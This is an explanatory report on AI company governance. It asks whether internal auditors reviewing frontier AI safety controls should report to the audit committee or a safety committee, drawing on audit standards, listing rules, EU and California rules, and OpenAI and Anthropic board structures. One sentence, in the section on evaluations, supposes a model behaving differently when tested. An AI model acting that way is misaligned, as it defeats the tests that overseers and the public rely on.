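# Should internal audit at AI companies report to the audit committee or the safety committee?

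## Internal audit, functional reporting and the two committees

A company's internal auditors examine, independently of its executives, whether its risk management, controls and governance work. Their head, the chief audit executive, answers to the board of directors. Boards usually delegate this oversight to their audit committee, a small group of directors who deal mainly with financial reporting. Companies that develop the most capable AI models also run risks that don't appear in financial accounts, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or a foreign state stealing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Some of these companies have a second board committee for safety and security. When internal auditors examine the controls against such severe harm (a safety audit), they could therefore report to the audit committee, the safety committee, both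 or the whole board. The choice affects what the auditors examine, who hears the results and who presses management to fix the problems they find.

### What internal auditors examine

Internal auditors work in separate assignments called engagements. In each one, they decide what criteria a process should meet, collect evidence of how it runs in practice and compare the two. They report any gap as a finding, normally with a recommendation, an owner and a date for repair. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example from an AI company. Investigators cannot reconstruct an incident from the logs because a routine retention rule deleted too much of the user's conversation before anyone looked. The auditors rate the gap as medium and recommend keeping flagged sessions for, say, 90 days, and management agrees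 to a due date.

The main difference between an internal auditor and a model evaluator is that the evaluator tests models, which nobody in that example did. An evaluator such as METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, reports on what a model can do. An internal auditor checks whether the company ran the right tests, whether the people interpreting them were free to give bad news, and whether anyone acted on the results. A safety team designs and runs safeguards, so its members cannot give an independent opinion on them. External auditors such as KPMG or EY are best known for the narrow task of judging whether the company prepared its financial statements according to a recognised accounting standard.

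Many people who write about AI call any audit by a company's own staff "internal". Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, a preprint that later went to the journal *Risk Analysis*, distinguishes this broad use from the technical one. A research team that checks its own company's model for bias has done an in-house audit, but this is internal audit in the technical sense only if the team belongs to a function that is independent of management and reports to the board.

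Directors need such a function because most of them are non-executives who work part-time and learn about the company mainly from its executives, who may pass on what they think the board would like to hear. Schuett describes this as a principal–agent problem, because the board is legally responsible for overseeing risk but the executives hold the information. A chief risk officer can tell the board how large a risk is, and the chief audit executive can tell it how far to trust that estimate. Schuett cites OpenAI as a cautionary case, where the directors who dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023 reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. Schuett adds that it is hard to tell what internal audit would have changed. That caution seems right, because auditors test processes, and doubts about one executive's candour are only partly about process.

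The usual way to describe these roles is the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's worldwide association. The current version, from July 2026, is one of the IIA's *Statements of Position* and is written mainly for boards. According to the summary by Mims (2026) in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, the first line is the managers and staff who run the operation and own its risks, the second is specialists who advise, monitor and challenge them, and the third is internal audit, which takes no management decisions. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) proposed the model for AI companies as a way to find risks that no team covers. In *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023), the first line at an AI provider is the department that develops and operates the system, and the second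 is a risk management department. Real AI companies fit these divisions less neatly, because the people who evaluate an AI model during training are often the people building it.

### What it means to report to a committee

The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the profession's rulebook, gives the chief audit executive a functional reporting line to the board and an administrative one, usually to an executive. The functional line consists of several powers, which are easier to consider separately.

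The charter is approved first. It sets internal audit's authority, its access to records and people, and its scope, which may cover the whole company or only part of it. Whoever approves the charter therefore decides whether safety audits can happen at all. The plan lists the engagements for the coming period, typically a year. The chief audit executive drafts it from an assessment of the company's risks, and the board approves it. In a sample plan by Gomez and colleagues, auditors spend 100 days on the company's tests for dangerous cyber capabilities, 100 on the classifiers that block harmful outputs, and 80 on incident response. A committee with power over the plan can move those days to an audit of revenue recognition, or move days from that audit to safety work. The budget determines how many days there are in total and whether there is money for outside specialists.

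The board also authorises the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive, with advice from senior management. It has less power over pay. Under the IIA's standards, the board gives management its views on the chief audit executive's performance and remuneration, and management runs the process. The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors in the United Kingdom recommends a stronger role for the audit committee, with direct involvement in the appointment, dismissal, resignation and pay of the head of internal audit. It also recommends that the committee challenge the chief executive where the auditor's independence could suffer.

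The remaining powers concern information and follow-up. The board receives audit results and hears about disputes, such as when management rejects a finding or tries to narrow an engagement, so that directors can decide whether to step in. It also meets the chief audit executive without management present. The IIA recommends at least one such meeting a year and regards quarterly meetings as leading practice. When the agreed date for fixing a problem has passed, the auditors check whether management has fixed it. Under guidance from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), the head of internal audit should alert the board's audit committee when management fails to follow up or accepts a risk it should not. The committee's other powers are worth little if it reads reports but never calls executives in to explain missed dates.

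Administrative reporting covers expenses, human resources and other day-to-day matters. It is less important than functional reporting, but it can still create conflicts of interest. The IIA prefers that the chief audit executive report administratively to the chief executive. It gives the example of a chief audit executive who reports administratively to the chief financial officer and has to audit the treasury, which that officer runs. An AI company would have a similar problem if its chief audit executive reported administratively to the head of research and audited the research division's model evaluations, whichever board committee internal audit reported to functionally.

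The eight functional powers cover the charter, plan, budget, appointment and removal, pay, receipt of results, private meetings and follow-up. They need not all sit with one body. Boards and executives already share the power over pay. The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors' *Governance of risk* has the functional line running to the board "or one of its committees", and the IIA's definition of a board leaves room for more than one body. A company could have the full board appoint the chief audit executive, the audit committee approve the budget, and the safety committee approve the safety engagements in the plan and receive their results. In its bulletin *Tone at the Top* (2019), the IIA asked directors whether it is wise for a chief audit executive to take some issues to a risk committee and others to the audit committee. It also raised the possibility of splitting the role itself.

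Some of the powers are easier to divide than others. A board can split the audit plan and reports by subject and reserve part of the budget. It cannot dismiss the chief audit executive for safety purposes only, though it could require both committees to agree to a dismissal. Proposing that internal audit "report to the safety committee" therefore settles very little, and two people who disagree about the proposal could want the same arrangement. It might mean that the committee gets a copy of certain reports, which hardly anyone would oppose, or that it can replace the chief audit executive, which would take a central power away from the audit committee.

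### The two committees in an ordinary year

An audit committee organizes its year around the accounts. Its members review the periodic results and the annual report before publication, agree the external auditor's plan, and hear the auditor's findings. EY's *Audit committee guide* lists corporate reporting, internal controls, risk management and the external audit as the core of the work, with cybersecurity, tax and legal compliance as frequent additions and sustainability reporting as a recent one. Internal audit fits into the same calendar. The committee approves its plan, takes reports through the year and follows up on anything overdue. It also holds private sessions with auditors. KPMG's *Audit committee toolkit* (2024) suggests that directors use a closed session to ask about management's attitude to financial reporting and controls, and whether the finance team and internal audit have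 enough people of the right quality. Apart from the reference to financial reporting, these are good questions for a safety audit too.

A safety committee's calendar is less settled than this. A safety committee here means a committee of directors, as distinct from a management group such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members work for the executives and so could not give internal audit an independent reporting line. The committee's work over the year depends largely on the company's safety framework, its published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. The natural agenda is the evaluation results for new models, the safeguards proposed for them, the security of the model weights, serious incidents and changes to the framework. Schuett notes that OpenAI's 2023 framework brought the board into certain decisions and allowed it to overrule management, and that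 Anthropic's required the board to approve updates. A board can delegate such work to a committee.

The two committees therefore work on different schedules. The audit committee mostly reviews periods that have closed, on dates known a year ahead. A safety committee's work clusters around model releases, and Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major releases at roughly 110 days. Safety committee members may also take part in a decision before it is final, so an audit of the release process would partly be an audit of them.

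### Why AI developers might need internal auditors at all

When Schuett wrote, public information suggested that none of the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, had an internal audit function, a board risk committee or a chief risk officer. The picture is now more mixed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of developers' published policies, notes that Microsoft describes its framework as subject to "independent internal audit". It gives Microsoft only half marks on this point because the company does not specify whether the auditors assess how well the risk controls work or only check that staff followed the procedure.

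Schuett's main argument is that developers depend on evaluations that no independent person inside the company checks for reliability. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and there is little historical data for estimating the risk. Evaluations can mislead in several ways. A developer may never test for the capability that matters. Laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The evaluators are often the model's own developers, who want to release it and may unconsciously play down a worrying result. Most tests record only what a model does, which would be poor evidence if the model learned to behave differently when tested. Internal auditors could review how the company picks its evaluations, sit in on the discussion of results and challenge convenient interpretations.

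The same reasoning applies to safety frameworks. The frameworks Schuett discusses commit a developer to pause if its safeguards are inadequate for a model's capabilities. A pause would be very expensive, so the people who judge the safeguards have a strong reason to find them adequate. Schuett proposes that auditors attend the meetings, interview the staff and read the documents. The board would then have a second account of how well the framework works, in addition to the executives' own. Schuett also suggests a less usual role for internal audit, as a confidential contact for an engineer who believes a model is dangerous when their manager wants to release it anyway.

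Schuett concedes three limits. Audits cause friction and may delay a release by weeks or months, though Schuett thinks a delay caused by a real flaw would benefit society and possibly the company. Senior managers can capture internal audit through informal influence, whatever the organisation chart shows, so Schuett considers external reviewers a necessary complement. The benefits also depend on the auditors, but few candidates know both auditing and AI, and the profession has traditionally concentrated on finance. The last two limits matter for the choice of committee. Directors who control the chief audit executive's job and budget are the main protection against capture, and the shortage of people who understand both fields presumably extends to the directors who would read the reports.

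The empirical support is weaker than the argument. Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance, but this may be because well-run companies are the ones that build good audit functions. None of the studies concerns an AI developer. Schuett's claim about the reporting line needs almost no evidence because it describes general corporate practice, in which internal audit reports to the board, "typically its audit committee". The article does not address whether AI developers should follow this practice.

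### Three levels of safety audit

Gomez and colleagues build on Schuett's work by asking how to set up the internal audit function in practice. They sort safety audits into three levels according to where the controls are located.

A model-level audit examines how the model behaves and how that behaviour is tested. For example, auditors might check whether the safety classifiers reliably block help with cyberattacks when someone tries hard to get around them. These audits provide the most direct evidence about the source of the danger, but they are also the most expensive, require scarce specialists, and go out of date quickly as attackers find new techniques.

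A system-level audit examines the safeguards around the model, such as access controls, monitoring and the protection of weights. It might test whether the incident response team can contain a confirmed case of misuse. Ordinary IT and security auditors can do much of this work with their existing methods, and the findings stay valid longer. However, they cannot learn from this work how dangerous the model is, and therefore how much the safeguards must withstand.

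Governance-level audits examine who makes decisions, what information they use, and who can stop them. Auditors might trace a release to check whether the model had the safety sign-offs that the company's own rules require. These audits rely mainly on interviews and documents, so they are cheap and disrupt engineers the least. The danger is that a company can get a clean report for procedures that don't work in practice. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit bureau Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies on paper in 2017 but left a known vulnerability unpatched until attackers used it.

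The levels matter for the reporting line because their reports require different expertise to understand. A director with a background in accounting could follow most governance-level reports and probably many system-level ones, but would find it harder to follow a report on whether a classifier holds up under adversarial pressure. At the governance level, however, auditors may have to examine the directors themselves, since Gomez and colleagues list board oversight and safety committees among its subjects, along with release gates and the power to override controls.

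Their paper covers four design questions. On scope, they favour auditing more than one level, since each level misses something on its own. On sourcing, they think an in-house chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists offers the most flexibility. On frequency, they treat annual audits as the baseline, with faster reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. On access, they would let auditors see sensitive technical material under safeguards such as secure rooms and time limits, and would require auditors to state plainly when restrictions weaken their conclusions.

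The four do not include which committee should receive the work, and the paper's passing references to committees differ. In the discussion of in-house teams, the auditors report to "the board or audit committee". In an appendix on planning, the board or a committee to which it has delegated the job, "typically risk", approves the audit plan. In a second appendix, the chief audit executive reviews the same plan with the audit committee during the year.

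## What professional standards, securities rules and AI rules require

None of the main rules on internal audit, listed companies or AI specifies which board committee should receive safety audits. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) comes closest, because it reserves some oversight of internal audit for the audit committee. But several of the largest American AI developers list their shares on Nasdaq, which doesn't require companies to have internal auditors. The internal audit profession's standards allow many arrangements, provided the auditors answer to directors rather than executives. The European Union's and California's rules for AI developers also leave the choice of committee to the company.

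### The "board" in the IIA's standards

Internal auditors commit in their charter to follow the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards*, which are not law, and an independent assessor checks their conformance at least once every five years. The standards list the board's duties as "essential conditions". If a board rejects one, the chief audit executive must explain how this could weaken the internal audit function. They can agree on a substitute and document why it is good enough. If they can't agree, the chief audit executive may conclude that the function does not conform, and the assessor can read the reasons.

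Most of the essential conditions that matter here are duties of "the board", which the IIA defines as the "highest-level body charged with governance". Its examples include a board of directors, an audit committee and any other body with authority over the relevant governance functions. In an organisation with more than one governing body, "the board" means "the body or bodies" with the power to give internal audit its authority, role and responsibilities. A committee, or two bodies together, can therefore be the board for this purpose.

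The definition's examples do not include a safety committee. Safety and audit committees both answer to the full board, so neither is a company's highest-level body. A stronger objection to counting a safety committee is that the definition was meant for other situations. The guidance mentions multinational organisations, the public sector and multi-tiered structures as places where several boards exist. Two committees of a single board are a different case, though nothing in the definition excludes them. If a company's structure differs from the definition, the chief audit executive must document the structure and explain how it fits.

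The earlier edition was clearer about delegation. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Glossary Comparison* (2024) prints the 2017 definition of "board" beside the current one. The 2017 term could also mean a committee to which the governing body had delegated "certain functions", such as the audit committee. That wording fits a division by subject quite well. The 2024 edition drops the wording about delegation and adds the phrase about several bodies. The change probably doesn't narrow the board's options, but neither edition describes a split between an audit committee and a safety committee.

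### Independence, and risks that management accepts

Standard 7.1, on organisational independence, requires the chief audit executive to confirm to the board at least once a year that internal audit is still independent, and to report any incident that may have compromised it. The charter records the reporting lines "as determined by the board".

The IIA lists situations that can impair independence. Managers may withhold records or staff, press auditors to change a finding, or try to narrow a scope the board has approved. Budget cuts may leave auditors unable to do their job, or the chief audit executive may have to audit an area they run. None of the examples involves a board committee that took part in the decision under audit, such as a safety committee that approved a model's release and later received the audit of that release. The general definition of independence, freedom from conditions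 that may impair unbiased work, is broad enough to cover this case. The chief audit executive would then have to document the problem and suggest safeguards, even though the directors involved may have the power to remove the executive.

A young AI developer might well ask its chief audit executive to build the compliance programme for its safety framework, since nobody else there knows how to design controls. The same standard permits this, but the chief audit executive's own team can't then provide assurance on that programme. An outside provider who reports independently to the board could do it. If the extra job is temporary, an independent third party must provide the assurance during that job and for 12 months afterwards.

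The IIA's standards require the chief audit executive to report two kinds of problem to the board. Standard 8.1 covers serious disputes with management. Standard 11.5 covers risks that management has chosen to accept. If the chief audit executive concludes that such a risk exceeds what the organisation is willing to bear, they must first discuss it with senior management, then take it to the board if that doesn't resolve the matter. They are not responsible for resolving the risk themselves.

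Suppose auditors find that a contractor could copy a model's weights, and the head of research decides to wait until after the next launch to fix this. The chief audit executive can tell the other executives, and then the directors, that the company is taking more risk than it agreed to take, but can't delay the launch.

This duty works best when the company has stated how much risk it will bear. A bank's board can set a limit on losses in dollars. An AI developer's nearest equivalent is the set of capability thresholds in its safety framework. A safety committee would probably know those thresholds better than an audit committee. Under the standards, however, the matter goes to "the board", so a company with both committees has to decide which one hears about it. It can do so when the board and the chief audit executive agree on criteria and a process for escalation, as Standard 8.1 requires.

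### Federal rules on audit committees

American securities law regulates audit committees in much more detail than internal audit. Rule 10A-3 under the Securities Exchange Act bars stock exchanges from listing a company whose audit committee fails certain requirements, subject to some exemptions and a chance to fix defects. The rule, titled *Listing standards relating to audit committees* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), covers the committee's independence, the external auditor, complaints, advisers and funding, but does not mention an internal audit function.

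Rule 10A-3 requires every member of the audit committee to be a director. Apart from their pay as directors, members may not accept any "consulting, advisory, or other compensatory fee" from the company, and they may not be affiliated with it. A safety researcher who sits on an AI company's board and also advises the company for a fee therefore cannot join the audit committee. The same researcher could chair the safety committee, and so could the chief executive, because the rule sets no independence test for safety committees. A board that moves safety audits from the audit committee to the safety committee may gain expertise, but it loses a legal guarantee of independence unless it writes an equivalent test into the safety committee's charter.

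The guarantee is weaker just after a company goes public. For the first 90 days after its registration takes effect, only one member of the audit committee has to pass the independence test. A minority of members may still fail the test until a year after registration takes effect.

The audit committee must also appoint, pay and oversee the accounting firm that audits the financial statements, and that firm must report directly to the committee. Rule 10A-3 has no corresponding requirement for internal auditors. The requirement for external auditors is probably why many people believe that American law makes "the auditors" report to the audit committee.

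The complaints procedure has a similar limit. The committee must arrange for the company to receive and handle complaints about "accounting, internal accounting controls, or auditing matters", and employees must be able to raise concerns about accounting or auditing anonymously. An engineer's report that colleagues skipped a test for biological weapons capability is not an accounting complaint. A report that executives pressed the internal auditors to soften a safety finding is harder to classify, because the rule doesn't define "auditing matters", though the surrounding words suggest financial audits. A company can choose to handle safety complaints through the same channel.

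Under the provisions on advisers and funding, an audit committee can hire independent lawyers and "other advisers" as it thinks necessary for its duties, and the company must provide the funding that the committee decides is appropriate. If the board has made the committee responsible for safety audits, it could use this power to hire specialists in model evaluation, and management could not refuse to pay. A safety committee has the same power only if the board grants it. Hiring specialists partly addresses the worry that accountants would not understand safety reports, although directors still need enough knowledge to choose an adviser and to notice when they need one.

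### The New York Stock Exchange

The NYSE's *Listed Company Manual* goes further than federal law by requiring every company within the scope of rule 303A.07 to have an internal audit function. The function must give management and the audit committee "ongoing assessments" of the company's risk management processes and internal controls. The company can outsource the function, but not to its external auditor. The audit committee helps the board oversee the function's performance, meets separately with the internal auditors from time to time, and discusses any problems in their performance with the full board.

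The commentary adds that the audit committee's functions under this rule "may not be allocated to a different committee". This restriction looks deliberate. The Exchange expressly lets boards assign the responsibilities of nominating and compensation committees to committees with other names, as long as all the members are independent, but it gives no such permission for audit committees.

The restriction covers only the functions in the rule, though, and these are fewer than the powers in a functional reporting line. Rule 303A.07 doesn't specify who approves the internal audit plan or appoints the chief audit executive. The audit committee must discuss the company's policies on risk assessment and risk management, but the Exchange doesn't require it to be "the sole body responsible" for them. Many companies, especially financial ones, manage risk through other mechanisms, which the audit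 committee should review "in a general manner" but need not replace. A board can therefore assign oversight of AI risk to a safety committee and still comply, as long as the audit committee keeps its oversight of internal audit.

A foreign company that qualifies as a "foreign private issuer" may follow its home country's practice instead of Rule 303A.07. The rule also generally does not apply to a company that lists only bonds or preferred shares in New York, although Rule 10A-3 may still apply.

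Newly listed companies currently have one year to set up internal audit. In August 2026 the Exchange proposed extending this to five years. According to the Exchange, quoted in Dunshee's *IPOs* (2026), new public companies are already busy upgrading their accounting systems and hiring staff, and new directors need time to learn the business before they can design a useful function. The Exchange also argued that investors have other protections, including the assessments of internal controls and the executive certifications under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that followed the Enron accounting scandal. CFO Brew's *NYSE proposal to push back internal audit timeline draws auditor opposition* reports that a coalition led by the IIA opposed the change and noted that the requirement was part of the Exchange's own post-Enron reforms.

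The argument about other protections is weak for an AI developer because those protections mostly concern financial reporting. None of them is likely to reveal that a team skipped a model evaluation or that the safeguards around the weights don't work. Under the proposal, a developer that listed in New York in 2027 could trade until 2032 without internal auditors. The audit committee would still influence the internal audit function early, because its charter must give it a role in overseeing the function's design during the transition period.

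### Nasdaq

In 2013 Nasdaq proposed a similar rule, which would have required every listed company to have an internal audit function overseen by the audit committee. It withdrew the proposal the same year after companies objected, largely because of the cost. Nasdaq still has no such requirement, though Cooley's *NYSE Proposes Extending Internal Audit Transition Period* notes that many larger Nasdaq companies have internal auditors anyway. The law firm adds that a longer transition period at the NYSE would narrow a difference between the two exchanges that can matter to companies deciding where to list.

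The difference matters for AI because Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all list on Nasdaq, and Anthropic applied to list there in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The American exchange rule that most clearly favours the audit committee therefore doesn't apply to the companies for which this question is most pressing.

### What a board can do with each power

Nasdaq's listing rules do not assign any of the eight functional powers over internal audit to a particular committee. The board could give all of them to the safety committee, divide them between committees or keep them for itself. The audit committee would still have to oversee the external auditor and the procedure for accounting complaints.

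In practice, the audit committee would probably want more than that. Public companies have to assess their controls over financial reporting, and internal auditors often do much of the testing. An audit committee that relies on this testing has good reason to want a say in the audit plan, the budget and the choice of chief audit executive. That is a practical reason for a single reporting line, but a Nasdaq board is free to decide that other considerations outweigh it.

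A New York Stock Exchange listing restricts the board more, though some restrictions are clearer than others. The clearest are that the audit committee must meet separately with the internal auditors and must receive their assessments of risk management and internal controls. A safety committee can also do both, but not in place of the audit committee.

The NYSE doesn't assign approval of the internal audit charter or plan to any particular body, so a safety committee could choose the safety engagements and approve that part of the plan. It could not use the charter to stop internal auditors from reporting to the audit committee on risk management, because the rule requires those reports. The audit committee must also discuss internal audit's responsibilities, budget and staffing with the external auditor, but that requirement doesn't give it the power to approve the budget.

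The rule doesn't mention the appointment, removal or pay of the chief audit executive, so a board could keep these decisions for itself. Giving the safety committee sole control over them would be riskier, since the audit committee must help oversee internal audit's performance and would find that difficult if other directors could dismiss the chief audit executive without consulting it. Follow-up on safety findings is easier to move to the safety committee, because whether management fixed a weakness is a separate matter from whether internal audit performed well. The safety committee could therefore call in the executives responsible for overdue safety findings.

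An unlisted company has the most freedom. Neither exchange's rules nor Rule 10A-3 applies to it, and it may not have an audit committee. Its board can assign all eight powers as it likes, subject to the company's founding documents and any promises to investors or lenders. The directors still have legal duties of oversight, but these don't prescribe a committee.

If the auditors follow the IIA's standards, directors at all three kinds of company can share the board's powers over internal audit among themselves but cannot hand them to executives.

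### Controlled companies

Both exchanges define a "controlled company" as one in which a single person, group or company holds more than half the votes for electing directors. The NYSE does not require such a company to have a majority of independent directors or independent nominating and compensation committees, but the company must still follow the rules on audit committees and internal audit. Nasdaq's exemptions are similar, and Rule 10A-3 has no exemption for controlled companies as such.

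Anthropic describes itself as a controlled company. It qualifies under the listing rules because a company belonging to its co-founders holds a special share with 50.1% of the general voting power. However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, has the general authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors.

Controlled company status does not let Anthropic put its executives on the audit committee after the initial transition period. It also has no effect on internal audit, since Nasdaq has no internal audit requirement to waive. It can affect a safety committee indirectly, because independent directors can be a minority of the board at a controlled company that uses the exemption, which leaves fewer of them for the safety committee. A company that qualifies for the exemption can decline to use it.

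### The European Union's code of practice

Developers can voluntarily use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for companies whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which includes risks of severe harm to public safety. Commitment 8 covers who inside the company is responsible for managing that risk.

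The Code distinguishes four roles. Executives who run research or products own the risk. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work without running the business that creates the risk. The other two roles, oversight and assurance, matter for reporting lines and are easy to confuse.

Oversight means supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk. A developer can satisfy this part of Commitment 8 by giving the role to a specific committee of its supervisory board (the directors who supervise the executives). The Code's examples are a risk committee and an audit committee, but a board safety committee also fits. The developer can also choose one or more suitable independent bodies, such as a council or board.

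Assurance means giving the supervisory board, or another suitable independent body, evidence about whether the company's risk processes are adequate. A chief audit executive, a head of internal audit or a relevant sub-committee might be responsible for it, for example, with support from an internal audit function or an equivalent. External assurance can supplement their work.

The Code therefore names the audit committee as a possible overseer of systemic risk but does not require safety audits to go to it. Under the Code's examples, a developer could have its safety committee both oversee the risk work and receive the internal auditors' reports on it. It could also send those reports to the audit committee instead, so that directors less involved in the work would judge it. The Code's reference to a sub-committee as a provider of assurance is harder to reconcile with the purpose of assurance.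 If a board chose its safety committee for both oversight and assurance, the same directors would supervise the work and vouch for it.

Commitment 8 also requires the company's management bodies to oversee whether the people in these roles have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Including computing power helps safety audits, because an auditor may need to rerun an evaluation to check whether the original result was reliable, and a budget drawn up for financial audits is unlikely to cover that.

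### California's frontier AI law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main governance duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it institutes "internal governance practices" to ensure it carries out the framework's processes. The act does not require an internal audit function or a particular board committee.

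The act does, however, require developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer's framework promises to send every safety audit to its safety committee, the developer is legally required to do so. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vaguer wording, such as "appropriate board oversight", which commits the developer to very little.

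The act also requires a complaints procedure similar to the one in Rule 10A-3. Large developers must give employees who assess or manage critical safety risks an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except that anyone accused in a report does not receive it. Federal law assigns accounting complaints to the audit committee, while the California act leaves the board to decide whether a committee should handle safety complaints.

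### The rules compared

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it fixes | What it leaves to the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* | Internal auditors who commit to them | A direct line to the board, annual confirmation of independence, escalation of serious disputes and excessive risks | Which committee or committees act as the board |
| Rule 10A-3 | Most companies with shares listed in the United States | An independent audit committee, which oversees the external auditor and accounting complaints | All functional powers over internal audit |
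| NYSE rule 303A.07 | Companies with common shares listed in New York, apart from foreign companies that follow home-country practice | An internal audit function, with its performance under the audit committee's oversight | Who approves the charter, plan and budget, who appoints the chief audit executive, and whether a safety committee also receives results |
| Nasdaq's listing rules | Companies listed on Nasdaq | An audit committee that meets Rule 10A-3 | Whether to have internal audit, and which body oversees it |
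| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 8 | Developers that sign the safety and security chapter | Clear responsibility for overseeing systemic risk and for providing assurance about it | Which committee oversees the risk, and which body receives the assurance |
| California's frontier AI act | Large frontier developers | A published framework that covers internal governance, compliance with it, and quarterly reports of employees' safety concerns to officers and directors | Whether to have internal audit, and which committee receives safety audits |

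## Board committees and internal audit at AI companies in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a committee of directors that could receive safety audit reports. OpenAI's safety committee belongs to its nonprofit foundation, while its audit committee belongs to the commercial company that the foundation controls. Anthropic's safety committee belongs to the company's board, which has so few non-executive directors that the safety and audit committees probably share members. It is harder to establish what either company's internal auditors do and which directors they answer to. "Not found" below means only that the published sources cited here don't contain the information, so the company may still have the committee or function.

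### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee since 2024

OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and three non-executive directors, Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman; Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June (OpenAI, 2024). IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024) reported that the committee also included the chief scientist and the executives in charge of alignment science, preparedness, safety systems and security. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. If internal audit had reported to this committee, an auditor who found a weakness in the preparedness team's tests would have reported it to a group that included the head of that team.

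The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing the company's safety processes and recommended, among other things, independent governance, which OpenAI adopted in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the new chair was Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Altman and the other executives were no longer listed.

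Together with the full board, the reformed committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its safety concerns. It would also approve a single framework with criteria for model launches, and that approval could matter later if auditors judged the framework inadequate. However, its information would come from company leaders, who would brief it on evaluations before major releases, and from regular contact with the safety and security teams. OpenAI didn't mention internal auditors. The committee therefore depended on the people it was overseeing to tell it how well they were doing, which is much the same problem that Schuett describes for boards in general.

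### Two boards at OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove all its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring in return for 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's compliance with them. One concession made the Safety and Security Committee a committee of the foundation's board, responsible for overseeing safety and security at the commercial company and the businesses it controls.

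The committee's strongest power comes from the memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that the committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Normally, though, management decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates makes the decision.

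The same agreements require the commercial company's board to have an Audit & Risk committee of independent directors. The two OpenAI committees that could receive safety audits therefore belong to the boards of different legal entities. If the commercial company employed a chief audit executive who reported functionally to the safety committee, that person would answer to directors of the foundation, which controls the company. The IIA's definition of a board refers to a "body or bodies" and includes guidance on multi-tiered structures, so it arguably fits OpenAI better than it fits a company with two committees under one board.

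However, the legal basis for such a line would be uncertain. The safety committee's rights over the commercial company rest on a contract, and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published the relevant language. OpenAI also has not published the foundation board's written consent that sets out the committee's authority, or explained what it counts as a "safety and security" matter. An audit of the isolated environments in which OpenAI tests its models would surely qualify, but an audit of sales staff who promise customers a launch date before the safety tests are finished might not. OpenAI is also reportedly planning to go public in 2027 or sooner, and the coalition wants confirmation that the committee would keep its rights afterward.

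OpenAI has agreed that directors of its commercial company may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The restriction should also apply to members of the Audit & Risk committee, since they are directors of that company. On paper, this weakens the objection that the committee would respond to a bad safety audit by weighing the repair against lost revenue. But its members handle the company's finances in the rest of their work, and it is hard to know how completely they can set those aside when they review a safety audit.

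The two boards also consist mostly of the same people. The *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page that grades OpenAI on its commitments, counts 11 directors on the foundation board, all but two of whom, Kolter and Paul Christiano, also sit on the commercial board. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation board on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the agreements' deadline for a second director who is not on the commercial board. According to Stokel-Walker, he attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer. Foundation directors do not automatically sit on the foundation's safety committee, and no source was found on whether Christiano has joined it.

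Every member of the safety committee other than Kolter, and Christiano if he belongs to it, must therefore also be a director of the commercial company. David Vélez and Robin Vince, whom OpenAI added to both boards in 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, which the coalition Not For Private Gain sees as a possible conflict of interest. We found no current list of members for either the safety committee or OpenAI's Audit & Risk committee. The coalition has asked OpenAI to disclose the Audit & Risk membership and the standard it uses to judge independence. Without both lists, outsiders cannot tell whether a safety audit would reach different people depending on which committee received it.

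### What is known about the committee's work

The best evidence that the safety committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also delayed models many other times by asking for information or more data before its final review. Kolter reported no pushback when the committee used its authority. Not For Private Gain, which is generally critical of OpenAI, calls this encouraging but notes that the details of when and why are missing.

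The testimony comes from the committee's own chair, so it is not independent evidence of the quality of its oversight. It does show that the directors looked at the evidence and sometimes found it insufficient, but not who checked the additional data. If the same teams prepared the original evidence and the additional data, the committee knew more about the model after the delay but had no new reason to trust the people who tested it.

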